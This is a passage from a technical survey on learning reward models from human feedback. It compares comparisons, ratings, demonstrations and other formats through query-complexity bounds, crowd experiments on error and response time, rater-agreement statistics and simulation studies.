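Zhao and Jun compare their rule with one that always picks the pair with the widest margin of error. In their example, each of d pairs depends on a different feature, and every gap is 1 except one, which has a small value ε. Under the width-based rule, the learner spreads its questions almost evenly over the pairs, so it needs on the order of d/ε² answers to determine the sign of the smallest gap. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, the learner stops asking about a pair once it has determined the sign of its gap, and needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

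Uncertainty sampling has the opposite fault, as one of their simulations shows. It had 100 pairs with 15 features; 60 pairs had large gaps and varied features, while the other 40 had small gaps and feature differences that lay in almost the same direction. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting those 40 and gained little information about the other directions, so its margins of error stayed wide for many of the pairs with large gaps. Zhao and Jun counted a pair as settled when its margin of error was smaller than its estimated gap. Uncertainty sampling settled far fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice. Zhao and Jun's method settled the most, after both about 10,000 and 20,000 answers, but the test suited it because it is designed to settle pairs in this sense.

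The method in that simulation is a practical version of a second algorithm, for which they prove a bound that depends on the gaps in the problem at hand. The main quantity is

ρ* = min over λ, max over pairs, of Δφᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ Δφ / gap².

Here λ is the share of questions asked about each pair, and H(λ) is the average Fisher information per question. Dividing the numerator by the number of answers gives the variance of a pair's estimated gap. The best λ therefore makes the estimates most precise where the gaps are smallest. With probability 1 − δ, the algorithm orders every pair correctly after a number of answers proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithms and some additional terms.

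Zhao and Jun also prove that any method with this guarantee needs an average of at least

8κρ* ln(1/(2.4δ))

answers, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest gap in the pool. The main terms of the two bounds therefore match up to logarithms and a factor of 1/(8κ), which is 19 if the largest gap is 5 and about 370 if it is 8.

The additional terms matter more in practice. The algorithm starts with a warm-up phase that gives a first estimate of the weights. For 100 pairs, 15 features and δ = 0.05, the paper's formula requires at least about 5 million warm-up answers, whereas the version in the simulation used 75. The algorithm in the proof must also repeat every question from its main phase, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions did not depend on the answers. The theorem describes how a problem's difficulty depends on its gaps, but it is little help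 in deciding how many answers a developer should collect.

Ordering every pair correctly is also a demanding goal. If each pair depends on its own feature, ordering two replies whose rewards differ by 0.01 takes about 8,000 times as many answers as ordering two whose rewards differ by 1, yet a chatbot that gives the worse reply from the closer pair loses only 0.01 in reward. Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should also order the lower-ranked replies correctly.

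### Choosing which attempts to compare

A robot that learns by acting has to produce the attempts that raters compare, rather than pick them from a ready-made pool. Searching all policies for the most informative attempt is computationally intractable. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces this search with random exploration. In each round, the robot draws a random set of reward weights, trains a policy for that reward with a standard algorithm, and asks a rater to compare an attempt by the new policy with one by the previous policy. The draws vary most in the directions that earlier comparisons covered least, so the robot tries behaviour whose value is still unclear.

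To find a policy with a loss of at most ε, this method needs on the order of d³/(αε²) comparisons, where α is again the smallest slope of the noise curve. The bound the paper quotes for the method of Wang, Liu and Jin has α² in place of α. If the largest possible reward gap rises from 5 to 8, the new bound grows by a factor of about 20, while the quoted bound grows by a factor of about 400. The new guarantee applies when the learner centres its draws on zero. If the learner centres them on its current estimate, it earns more reward while it learns, but the proof then covers the total loss during learning instead of the loss of the final policy.

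A second version of the method combines this exploration with D-optimal design to ask fewer questions. The robot collects pairs of attempts without asking about them until together they would increase the determinant of its design matrix by a set factor. It then repeatedly picks the pair that increases the determinant most, and stops once the determinant is as large as it would be if raters had judged every pair once. It may pick some pairs several times and skip others. Raters can judge the selected pairs in parallel, as a batch. With ten suitably scaled features, 10,000 rounds and a factor of 2, the paper's bound allows about 100 batches.

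The design matrix here is the sum of ΔφΔφᵀ plus a small constant term, without the factor p(1 − p). The greedy step therefore favours pairs with very different features even when the winner is obvious. In the example with length and politeness, it would choose pair B however predictable the answer was.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues don't prove that the second version asks fewer questions. They cite a result showing that, in the worst case, any learner whose total loss over T rounds is of order √T needs on the order of T comparisons. Their evidence for a saving comes from a simulation in which a cart balances a pole and a program calculates preferences from the true reward. Over ten runs, the version with D-optimal design reached the highest reward of their three methods and asked far fewer questions than the other two. They acknowledge that the method still needs to be tested on harder tasks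 with real answers.

### Choosing the format

The same calculation can decide whether to ask for a comparison at all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options C. The probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β E[r(ψ(c))]) / (sum of exp(β E[r(ψ(c′))]) over all c′ in C).

The function ψ translates an option into robot behaviour, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. For a comparison, C contains two attempts and ψ leaves them unchanged, so the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry with σ = 1/β. For a demonstration, in which the person performs the task, C contains every attempt the person could have made. When a person switches the robot off, C contains two options, stopping the robot and letting it continue.

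With n formats to choose from, the learner asks for the format i that maximises

E[log(P(c | r, Cᵢ) / average of P(c | r′, Cᵢ) over the learner's beliefs about r′)].

This is again the expected information gain, but each format has its own set of possible answers. Jeon and colleagues note that the learner can also account for each format's cost. In their simulated environments, demonstrations were the best choice at first, and comparisons became better later.

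Suppose, for example, that a robot can take eight routes, each equally likely to be the best, and the person never errs. A demonstration identifies the best route and gives 3 bits of information, while a comparison gives 1 bit. A second demonstration of the same task would show the same route and add no information, but a comparison between two of the other routes could still add up to 1 bit. If a demonstration takes four times as long as a comparison, comparisons give more information per minute from the start.

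Ratings fit this scheme less easily, because a score is not a piece of robot behaviour. Jeon and colleagues cover a simple case in which the person either rewards or punishes an attempt. They cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so they model a reward as a choice of the robot's attempt over the one the person had in mind. The rating is then a comparison with an attempt the learner may never see.

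The calculation also depends on accurate values of β. A person may compare two attempts reliably but be clumsy at steering the robot. A learner that uses the same β for comparisons and demonstrations will then request too many demonstrations and give them too much weight.

### Optimising by comparisons

Sometimes the learner can create any item and only needs to find the best one. For example, an audiologist adjusting the d settings of a hearing aid can ask the wearer to compare the current settings with slightly different ones, then move in the preferred direction. The audiologist is estimating the gradient of an unknown quality function f, which points in the direction in which quality rises fastest.

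If the wearer never errs, or errs at a fixed rate below ½, finding this direction to within ε takes on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons, according to earlier results cited by Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong. This is because the learner still gets reliable answers when comparing almost identical settings. Under Thurstone and Bradley-Terry, those answers are nearly coin flips, and Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons no longer grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. It rises to the order of d²/ε⁴, or d²/ε³ if the curvature of f also changes smoothly. With ten settings and ε = 0.1, the three formulas give about 46, 1 million and 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

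The two larger numbers follow from a trade-off between noise and bias. The learner picks a random direction u of length 1 and compares the current settings x with x + hu. It records the vector u if the new settings win and −u if they lose, multiplies the result by d/(2h), and averages over T comparisons. The variance of this average is at most d²/(4h²T), so larger steps reduce the noise. They also increase the bias, because the slope of f changes between x and x + hu. The bias is proportional to h, so an error of ε requires h of order ε and T of order d²/(h²ε²) = d²/ε⁴. If the curvature changes smoothly, most of the bias from opposite directions cancels and only a term of order h² remains. Then h can be of order √ε, which reduces T to order d²/ε³.

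No other method based on comparisons can improve on these orders, even if it knows the exact noise curve and can compare any two points. Estimating a gradient from noisy values of f gives the same orders. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht reached a similar conclusion in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere and so have a single minimum. When a comparison's accuracy above chance is proportional to the gap between the two values, the remaining error after T answers is of order 1/√T, just as with noisy values. As with fixed items, the choice between comparisons and numbers changes the constant but not the rate at which errors fall.

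Chen and colleagues' results require a limit on how steep f can be, for the same reason that estimating scores requires a score range B. T comparisons can produce only 2^T patterns of answers, so for a given sequence of random choices an estimate can take at most 2^T values. Without that limit, the true slope can be arbitrarily far from all of them. As with scores, comparisons don't determine the unit of measurement, but the learner can still follow the gradient uphill. Their method takes on the order of d²/ε⁶ comparisons, or d²/ε⁵ with smooth curvature, to reach settings where the win probability rises by less than ε per unit of change in any direction.

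Random errors can even help when each answer comes from a different person. Suppose raising a setting by one unit improves the sound by 3 points for half of all wearers and worsens it by 1 point for the other half, an average gain of 1. In a second population, half gain 1 point and half lose 3, an average loss of 1. If wearers never err, half of them prefer the higher setting in both populations, so the learner cannot tell from comparisons which way to move. Now suppose wearers do err, and the probability of choosing a setting rises smoothly with its advantage in points, along the same curve for everyone, with slope γ at zero. A randomly chosen wearer then prefers a small increase h with probability ½ + γh in the first population and ½ − γh in the second. The learner can find the right direction because wearers who are affected more by the change answer more consistently. This fails if γ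 varies between wearers in the wrong way. For example, if the wearers who gain 3 points are also three times as noisy as the rest, the increase is chosen half the time, although it improves the sound on average.

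## Experiments with people: error, time and bits per second

Whether comparisons or ratings need fewer answers depends on how noisy people's answers are, which only experiments can measure. One of the oldest findings is a limit on absolute judgements, in which a person names or scores one item without another to compare it with. Listeners asked to identify tones make no mistakes with two or three different tones and rarely make them with four, but they often make mistakes with five or more. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, puts the limit at about 2.5 bits per judgement, which is about as much information as a person would give by sorting tones into five or six equally common groups without error.

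Miller calls this limit the channel capacity. As an experimenter adds tones, the information in the answers rises and then levels off. If people rate quality the way they identify tones, longer rating scales run into the same limit. A 100-point scale could carry 6.6 bits, but a rater with a capacity of 2.5 bits would in effect distinguish fewer than six levels. In the Gaussian model, with true scores spread evenly over the scale, 2.5 bits corresponds to an error of about 5 points. A 20-step scale would then keep about 90% of the Fisher information in a judgement, so a developer would gain very little by offering 100 steps.

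Chatbot replies differ in accuracy, style and length, while the tones differ only in pitch, so the limit for replies could be higher or lower. Miller lists the seven-point rating scale among many sevens that seem to form a pattern, but he suspects a coincidence. The limit applies only to absolute judgements, so a listener who can't name a tone may still hear at once that it is higher than another.

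### Direct comparisons against sorted ratings

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly gave each worker a version with either comparisons or ratings. They turned the ratings into comparisons by sorting each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error. The times in the table are medians for a whole task.

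| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, sorted ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines for a product | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
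| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Direct comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, but most of the differences were small. If each version had 50 workers who gave ten answers each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 5 percentage points. Only the differences for the circles and the piano notes were clearly larger than that.

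Ties account for part of the difference. The published standard deviations imply that about 18% of the sorted pairs of circles were tied, presumably because workers rounded their estimates, and that about 8% were in the wrong order. Rounding cannot reverse an order, so workers who compared circles by silently scoring them, with the same error but no rounding, would still get those 8% wrong and would also get some of the tied pairs wrong. If they got a third of the tied pairs wrong, their total error would be 14%. Workers who compared the circles directly were wrong only 6% of the time. For the piano notes, the same calculation gives about 25% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 20% for direct comparisons.

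These two tasks are good evidence against the premise of the data-processing argument, that a comparison is just two sorted ratings. Shared errors cannot explain the results, because both ratings in a sorted pair came from the same worker and any shared error had already cancelled. The premise may still hold for other tasks, such as judging which of two texts has more spelling mistakes. A worker can hardly do that without counting the mistakes in each text, and direct comparisons and sorted ratings had almost the same error on that task.

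The error rates also give a rough estimate of the noise. If all pairs in a task were equally far apart, σ² would be about 0.75σ_c² for the circles and 0.86σ_c² for the piano notes. Both values are below the small-gap break-even point per answer but above the break-even point per item read. Even on these two tasks, which suit comparisons best, comparisons would probably be more efficient than ratings only if the budget limits the number of answers.

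Workers finished the comparison versions in 44% to 73% of the time the rating versions took, but a single comparison was not necessarily faster than a single rating. If the workers compared items in separate pairs, they gave half as many answers as workers who rated every item, so each comparison took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a rating.

### Estimating scores from five workers

Lower error in single answers should lead to better estimates of the true scores. Shah and colleagues checked this on three of the tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers at random from each version and estimated the scores by maximum likelihood. This time they used the ratings as numbers instead of sorting them. They scaled the true scores so that the largest was 1 in absolute value. Kendall's tau in the table is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

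| Task | Squared error per item, comparisons | Squared error per item, ratings | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Squared error was slightly lower with ratings on the spelling task and lower with comparisons on the other two. The published margins of error are between 0.03 and 0.06, so only the difference on the distances task is clear. Comparisons ordered the items better in all three tasks, by more than the margins of error.

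Most of the squared errors are large. If the true scores were evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a learner that gave every item a score of zero would have an error of about 0.4. Only the comparisons of distances gave a much lower error. Five workers could tell the learner something about the order of the items but very little about the distances between them.

Shah and colleagues note that ratings did best on spelling, where the error rates of ratings and comparisons were closest. But this doesn't explain the result for distances, where the error rates differed by only 3 points and the estimates differed most. Sorting one worker's ratings put 80% of the pairs in the right order, a tau of 0.6. The pooled ratings of five workers had a tau of 0.085, barely better than a random order, although pooling normally makes an order more reliable. A few very wrong numbers could be the cause. If one worker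 enters a distance ten times too long, it dominates an average of five answers but causes at most a couple of errors when that worker's ratings are sorted. If so, comparisons did better because they limit how much a single answer can distort the estimate, and a learner that used the median rating might have closed much of the gap.

The experiment assigned five workers to each format but didn't equalize the number of answers or the time spent, so it can't show which format gives better estimates for the same money.

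### Bits per second

When rich answers take longer, a developer needs to know how much information each second of a rater's time provides. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues define the information rate as

information rate = expected information in an answer / expected cost of the answer,

and choose the format and the number of items that maximise it. They measured cost in seconds. In their study, people either chose the most positive word from a list and labelled it as positive or negative, or ranked the whole list and marked where the positive words ended. After quality checks, the researchers had times from 83 people for choices and 63 for rankings, on lists of two to eight words. For a list of K words, the fitted times in seconds are

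choice: 4.01 + 0.63K

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41K.

Each extra word adds seven times as much time to a ranking as to a choice. The lines fit the average times closely, but list length explains only 11% of the variation in individual times for choices and 37% for rankings. People answered questions from late in learning as quickly as early questions of the same length, although the researchers had expected the late ones to be harder because the program asks about borderline words by then.

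The next table combines these times with the number of questions the program needed to sort words with 75% accuracy. The last column shows the maximum number of bits an answer can carry, divided by the time the answer takes.

| Answer | Questions | Seconds each | Total time | Maximum bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes | 0.23 |
| Choice from four words, with label | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes | 0.46 |
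| Ranking of four words, with cut-off | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes | 0.40 |

Compared with labels, rankings reduce the number of questions by a factor of almost seven but the total time by a factor of only 1.7. Choices need more than twice as many questions as rankings but take slightly less total time. The maximum bits per second predict these time savings well. They are 2.0 times as high for choices as for labels, and 1.7 times as high for rankings, using the corrected ceiling of 6.9 bits per ranking.

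The times come from people, but the numbers of questions come from simulated annotators, which draw a score for each word from the spread of human scores in an existing dataset and derive the label, choice or ranking from those scores. The simulation therefore leaves out any drop in care that real people may show when ordering the last two words of a ranking. The time of 4.37 seconds for a label seems to be an extrapolation, because it is the average of the two fitted lines for a list of one word, and the study had no such lists.

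There is some evidence that people find rankings harder to get right. Quality checks removed 18 of the 101 participants from the choice data and 38 from the ranking data. The checks required an exact match with the expected answer, and a ranking with a cut-off can fail to match in more ways. A developer would normally have to pay for the discarded answers too. If the excluded participants worked at the same speed as the rest, including their time raises the total to 62 minutes for choices and 88 minutes for rankings, close to the 95 minutes for labels.

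The best length of list also depends on the format. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimate that the information rate of a choice peaks at three words, while that of a ranking keeps rising up to ten, the longest list they considered. They estimate a higher rate for rankings than for choices at every list length, although the totals above slightly favour choices at four words. They report that selecting questions by information rate reduces learning time by more than 57% compared with labels. This figure relies on rankings of ten words, but nobody in the study had to rank more than eight, so it assumes that people don't slow down further on longer lists. When the researchers tried a different set of response times, the best question became a choice between two words.

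Single words take almost no time to read, unlike most chatbot replies. If the items were replies that each took a minute to read, and the numbers of questions stayed the same, labels would take 23 hours in total, choices 32 and rankings 14. Choices would drop from first place to last, because the rater reads four replies and reports on only one of them. Rankings would therefore be better than choices for long replies, provided that raters can rank four of them without rereading.

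### A slider against three options

Graded comparisons require no extra reading, so the only added work is deciding how strong a preference is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, tested whether the extra detail helps a robot learn how to serve a drink. Participants watched pairs of videos that differed in the choice of drink, the robot's speed and its path around a pan. For some pairs, they moved a slider with 21 positions, from a strong preference for one video to a strong preference for the other. For other pairs, they chose the first video, the second or "About Equal".

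The researchers ran two experiments. The first had 18 participants and used randomly chosen pairs for both formats, and the second had 14 participants and used pairs chosen for their expected information. Each participant gave ten answers in each format. The learner then showed the participant the movement it estimated to be best, and the participant rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched their preferences.

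In both experiments, the learner trained on slider data predicted each participant's answers to ten further questions more accurately (p < 0.001). In the main test, those answers were also slider positions, which favoured this learner because its training data showed how far each participant tends to move the slider.

Participants' ratings of the final movements did not differ significantly between the three-option format and the slider. Ratings were slightly higher for the three-option format with random pairs and for the slider with selected pairs. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a moderate difference. Participants found the three options easier to use (p < 0.01) and did not find the slider significantly more expressive.

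Noise in the answers helps explain why the slider gained so little. Wilde and colleagues first compared the formats in a simulated driving task, where the slider position had a random error of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. With selected questions, the learned behaviour earned 97% of the possible reward after 20 three-option answers and 100% after 20 slider answers. Trials with people led them to use an error of 0.35 in the robot study. If true preferences are spread evenly over the scale and both formats have the same error, a slider position carries about 2.4 bits and a three-option answer 1.2 bits when the error is 0.1. When it is 0.35, they carry 0.9 and 0.7 bits. The slider's advantage therefore falls from twice the information to about a third more, and slower slider answers could cancel that. The researchers take the large error as a sign that their model of slider answers may be wrong.

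### How often raters agree

Researchers who collect human judgements of language-model output often report how well their raters agree, which gives a rough measure of noise when there is no correct answer. The percentage of identical answers is a poor way to compare formats, because two people who answer at random agree half the time on a comparison but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. Statistics such as kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. They are 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

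The correlation between two raters can even be converted to bits. If both raters read the same true score with independent Gaussian errors of equal size, and r is their correlation, one rating carries

−½ log₂(1 − r)

bits about that score. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for language models, three people scored the same 300 items, and their correlations with one another were between 0.69 and 0.72. Each score therefore carried 0.8 to 0.9 bits. To reach Miller's 2.5 bits, the correlation would have to be 0.97. Three language models that scored the same items correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.79 to 0.86, but only at 0.59 to 0.70 with one of the human raters. The models probably share some errors, so the formula would overstate how much their scores reveal about human judgement.

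Agreement also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used the same five-point scale to rate how similar two language-model replies were in form, in meaning and overall. Alpha was 0.61 for form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for meaning. When the same annotators rated some pairs again in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point, and the average change was at most 0.33 points. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from lasting differences between annotators. Some may tend to give higher ratings, and some may have a different idea of what counts as the same meaning.

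A fair test of comparisons against ratings needs the same items and the same measure of agreement. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) comes close, though its experts made aesthetic judgements instead of judging chatbot replies. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The raters used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The comparisons also had a calibration problem, because some annotators never declared a tie and others did so for up to a quarter of the pairs. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the group.

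Evidence from language-model output is less favourable to comparisons. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three annotators judged the same conversations. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of yes-or-no labels but only 58% of comparisons, and kappa for comparisons ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. If each comparison is a noisy reading of a preference that all the annotators share, 58% agreement means that a comparison matches that preference about 70% of the time and gives about 0.1 bits of information about it. But the labels and comparisons covered different things, so the format may not be the cause of the lower agreement. Agreement on comparisons was much better in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), where three people judged each pair of model-generated interfaces, with ties allowed, and kappa was 0.53.

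Other studies use both formats but measure agreement differently in each. *Frankentext* (2025) reports raw agreement of 67% to 97% for judgements of single machine-written stories, and an alpha of 0.81 for comparisons of the stories' language. These figures don't show which format was more reliable.

Annotators can disagree because their preferences differ, not only because they make errors. *AttuneBench* attributes its low agreement on comparisons to such differences, and the two annotators who agreed least also differed most in age, sex and mental health. A developer who wants one reward function for everyone has to treat these differences as error, but one who wants a chatbot to adapt to each user can learn each person's preferences from the same answers.

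## Simulations and reward-model training

Learning curves need thousands of answers, more than most studies with people can collect, so researchers often use simulated raters. A simulated rater is a program that takes the true scores, adds random errors of a chosen kind, and reports a comparison, a rating or some other answer. Researchers can use simulations to test how many answers a method needs under the chosen noise and whether it still works when the learner's noise model is slightly wrong, but not whether people make errors of that kind or size. This limitation matters most when a simulation compares formats, because the researcher chooses σ and σ_c, and their ratio largely determines which format needs fewer answers.

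### Comparisons and ratings at the same price

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, simulated a learner that can use both formats at once. Their model treats a rating as a comparison between the item and a hidden reference item, whose score the learner also estimates. An answer r is a number in a fixed range, and its probability is proportional to

f(r) e^(r × gap),

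where f(r) describes how often each answer occurs when the gap is zero. If r can take only two values, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The first test used 100 items with normally distributed scores. The learner received between 10 and 100,000 answers, with a comparison counting the same as a rating. The answers were all comparisons, all ratings, or half of each, and the items and pairs were chosen at random. As the number of answers grew, the correlation between estimated and true scores rose towards 1 in all three cases. The correlations were nearly the same, though slightly higher with comparisons. The results hardly changed when the learner assumed the wrong shape for the noise distribution.

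This agrees with the theorem that the two formats differ only by a constant factor. In this simulation, comparisons and ratings are both numbers with equal noise, so when gaps are small, the formulas for the summed error imply that comparisons have about half the squared error of the same number of ratings. A factor of two is hard to see on a graph whose budgets span four powers of ten.

### When a mixture does better

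Fageot and colleagues then looked for conditions in which a mixture beats either format alone. They changed several things together:

- A comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, and every answer had only two possible values.
- The true scores came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces a few extremely high and low values.
- The accuracy measure, a weighted correlation, gave each item a weight of e^w, so errors about the top items counted most.
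- The learner collected its ratings first and used them to choose pairs, favouring items with high estimated scores.

In one variant, the items belonged to five known clusters, and items in the same cluster shared part of their score. At the largest budget, 100,000 units, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with a mixture. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each format received at least 10% of the budget. A mixture was also best without the clusters, and in a version where answers were numbers and a comparison used three times as much of the budget as a rating.

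Two-valued ratings are bad at separating top items for the same reason that a star design with a distant reference item is. If two items lie far above the reference, raters approve of both almost every time. Comparing the two directly is more informative, but a learner that picks pairs at random rarely does so. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and 100,000 units are enough for 12,500 comparisons, so each pair comes up about 2.5 times. The learner that mixes ratings and comparisons can use ratings, which use fewer units, to find the top items and then compare those items many times.

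The comparison-only learner had no ratings to help it choose pairs, so some of the gain came from better pairs rather than from combining ratings and comparisons. A fairer baseline would use its early comparisons to choose later ones.

The accuracy measure also makes the gain hard to interpret. In a typical draw of 100 Cauchy scores, the best item leads the second by about 20 points and has hundreds of millions of times as much weight. The formula as printed would therefore give a value close to 1 for any method that gives the best item a positive score, which doesn't fit the reported 0.6. The actual calculation may have subtracted the averages first, in which case the result would mostly reflect whether the learner put the top two items in the right order.

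Two other assumptions favor the mixture. With a tenth of the budget spent on comparisons, the learner receives 900 independent ratings of every item, but Fageot and colleagues concede that one person could not realistically supply several independent ratings of the same item. A comparison also uses eight times as much of the budget as a rating, whereas Shah and colleagues found that crowd workers took at most about 1.5 times as long over a comparison as over a rating. A learner gains less from using ratings to find the top items when comparisons use less of the budget.

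### Six kinds of feedback under noise

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated a wider range of formats. Six of their ten tasks involved simulated bodies learning to run, walk, hop or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three were driving problems. For each task, they recorded segments of behaviour up to 50 steps long from programs at different stages of training. They then generated 10,000 answers of each type in the table.

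| Feedback type | What the simulated rater gives |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for one segment |
| Comparison | The better of two segments |
| Demonstration | A segment performed by an expert program |
| Correction | An improved version of a given segment |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters |

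Without noise, several types of feedback did at least as well as comparisons. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best behaviour, though demonstrations were best for the swimmer. In some tasks, including the swimmer, no type came close to the results of training on the true reward.

Metz and colleagues then added errors whose nominal standard deviation ranged from 0.1 to 3 times the range of the rewards. As the errors grew, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward fell for most types of feedback. Descriptions held up best, while ratings and comparisons lost more. Demonstrations were less affected, but their correlation was low from the start.

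Descriptions do better partly because of how the simulation is set up. A description gives the exact reward for one kind of step, whereas a rating gives a single rounded score for up to 50 steps. With 10,000 segments and 10,000 clusters, each description also averages about 50 steps, and the simulation adds noise only after that. A person would have to give an exact value for an abstract group of situations, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such answers are hard to collect.

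The results also can't show whether comparisons are more reliable than ratings, because the simulated rater adds noise to each segment's reward and prefers the segment with the higher noisy reward. This is the silent-scoring premise, which the crowd experiments with circles and piano notes contradict. The rating noise is unusual too, because Metz and colleagues cut off the normal distribution at the ends of the scale. At a noise level of 0.5, a segment that deserves a 10 gets 6.6 on average and one that deserves a 1 gets 4.4, so the noise also pulls ratings toward the middle of the scale.

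As in the proofs on learning a policy, an accurate reward didn't guarantee good behaviour. For a four-legged body called Ant, the learned reward correlated highly with the true one but the behaviour was poor. For a simulated humanoid, some rewards that correlated poorly with the true one still produced near-expert behaviour. Moderate noise improved the final behaviour in some cases, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that noise made the learner rely less on pairs whose two options were almost equally good.

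Averaging the predictions of all six reward models worked as well as the best single feedback type in one running task, but no better than a typical single type in a walking task. In preliminary trials, combinations usually did better without corrections, the weakest type, so adding types helped only when the added answers were good enough.

### Assuming the wrong noise

A learner that chooses between formats needs to know how reliable each one is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the learner misjudges that reliability. They measured reliability by β, which is 1/σ, and compared three formats: demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops.

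Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, in which the person chooses from everything the robot could do, carry the most information only when the person is reliable. When they gave all formats the same low β, comparisons were more informative. In a small constructed example, demonstrations became more informative than comparisons once β rose above about 1.

A version of that example with specific numbers shows why. Suppose a person cares only about a robot's speed or only about its noise, and wants either more or less of it, which makes four possible rewards. For each aspect, the robot has one extreme route and ten mild routes in each direction, for a total of 44. For the aspect the person cares about, extreme routes are worth 2 or −2 and mild routes 1 or −1. Routes for the other aspect are worth 0. The person can either demonstrate any of the 44 routes or compare the two extreme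 routes for one aspect.

| β | Bits from the comparison | Bits from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

An unreliable person often demonstrates a mild or irrelevant route, which reveals little. The comparison removes those options, but the learner may ask about the wrong aspect, so it provides at most half a bit no matter how reliable the person is.

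Suppose the true β is 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. The comparison then gives 0.50 bits and the demonstration less than 0.01, but a learner that assumes β is 1 for both would consider them almost equally informative. Ghosal and colleagues ran a simulation with these true values in a grid of coloured squares, and found that using the correct β to choose questions made a large difference. In another simulation, where demonstrations were the most reliable format and the learner overestimated β for every format, the β used to interpret the answers mattered more than the β used to choose questions.

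Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option that is 1 point worse than the alternative. If the learner assumes β = 1, the odds against this choice are 2.7 to 1, and it treats the choice as a fairly ordinary mistake. If it assumes β = 10, the odds are 22,000 to 1, so it will reject the true reward in favour of almost any other explanation. The developer can estimate β beforehand by telling people a reward and asking them to answer according to it. Twenty such answers per format were enough in the simulations.

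Estimating β can also compensate for some kinds of bias. When simulated people were both short-sighted and too focused on extreme rewards, the learner lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour if it assumed β = 1, but only 11% if it estimated β. Estimating β didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes.

A test with seven people gave similar results. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards, using controls designed to make demonstrations difficult. Estimating β reduced the loss from demonstrations, and it helped especially when the learner could choose between the formats. It made little difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. Ghosal and colleagues did not include ratings, but a learner that chooses between ratings and comparisons faces the same problem.

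### Training reward models on grades

Studies of language models can use real human answers, because several public datasets contain graded comparisons. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with a loss designed for grades. They assume that the rater perceives the gap with logistic noise and reports a grade according to thresholds ζ_k:

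P(grade is at most k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ζ_k − gap))).

This is the threshold rule for graded comparisons, with a logistic curve in place of the normal curve. The learner estimates the thresholds along with the rewards, so it doesn't have to assume that "much better" means a particular win rate. Seven grades need six thresholds, or three if the learner assumes that raters treat the two replies symmetrically. Afsharrad and colleagues also penalise large thresholds, because otherwise, once the learner fits every training grade correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up all the rewards and thresholds together.

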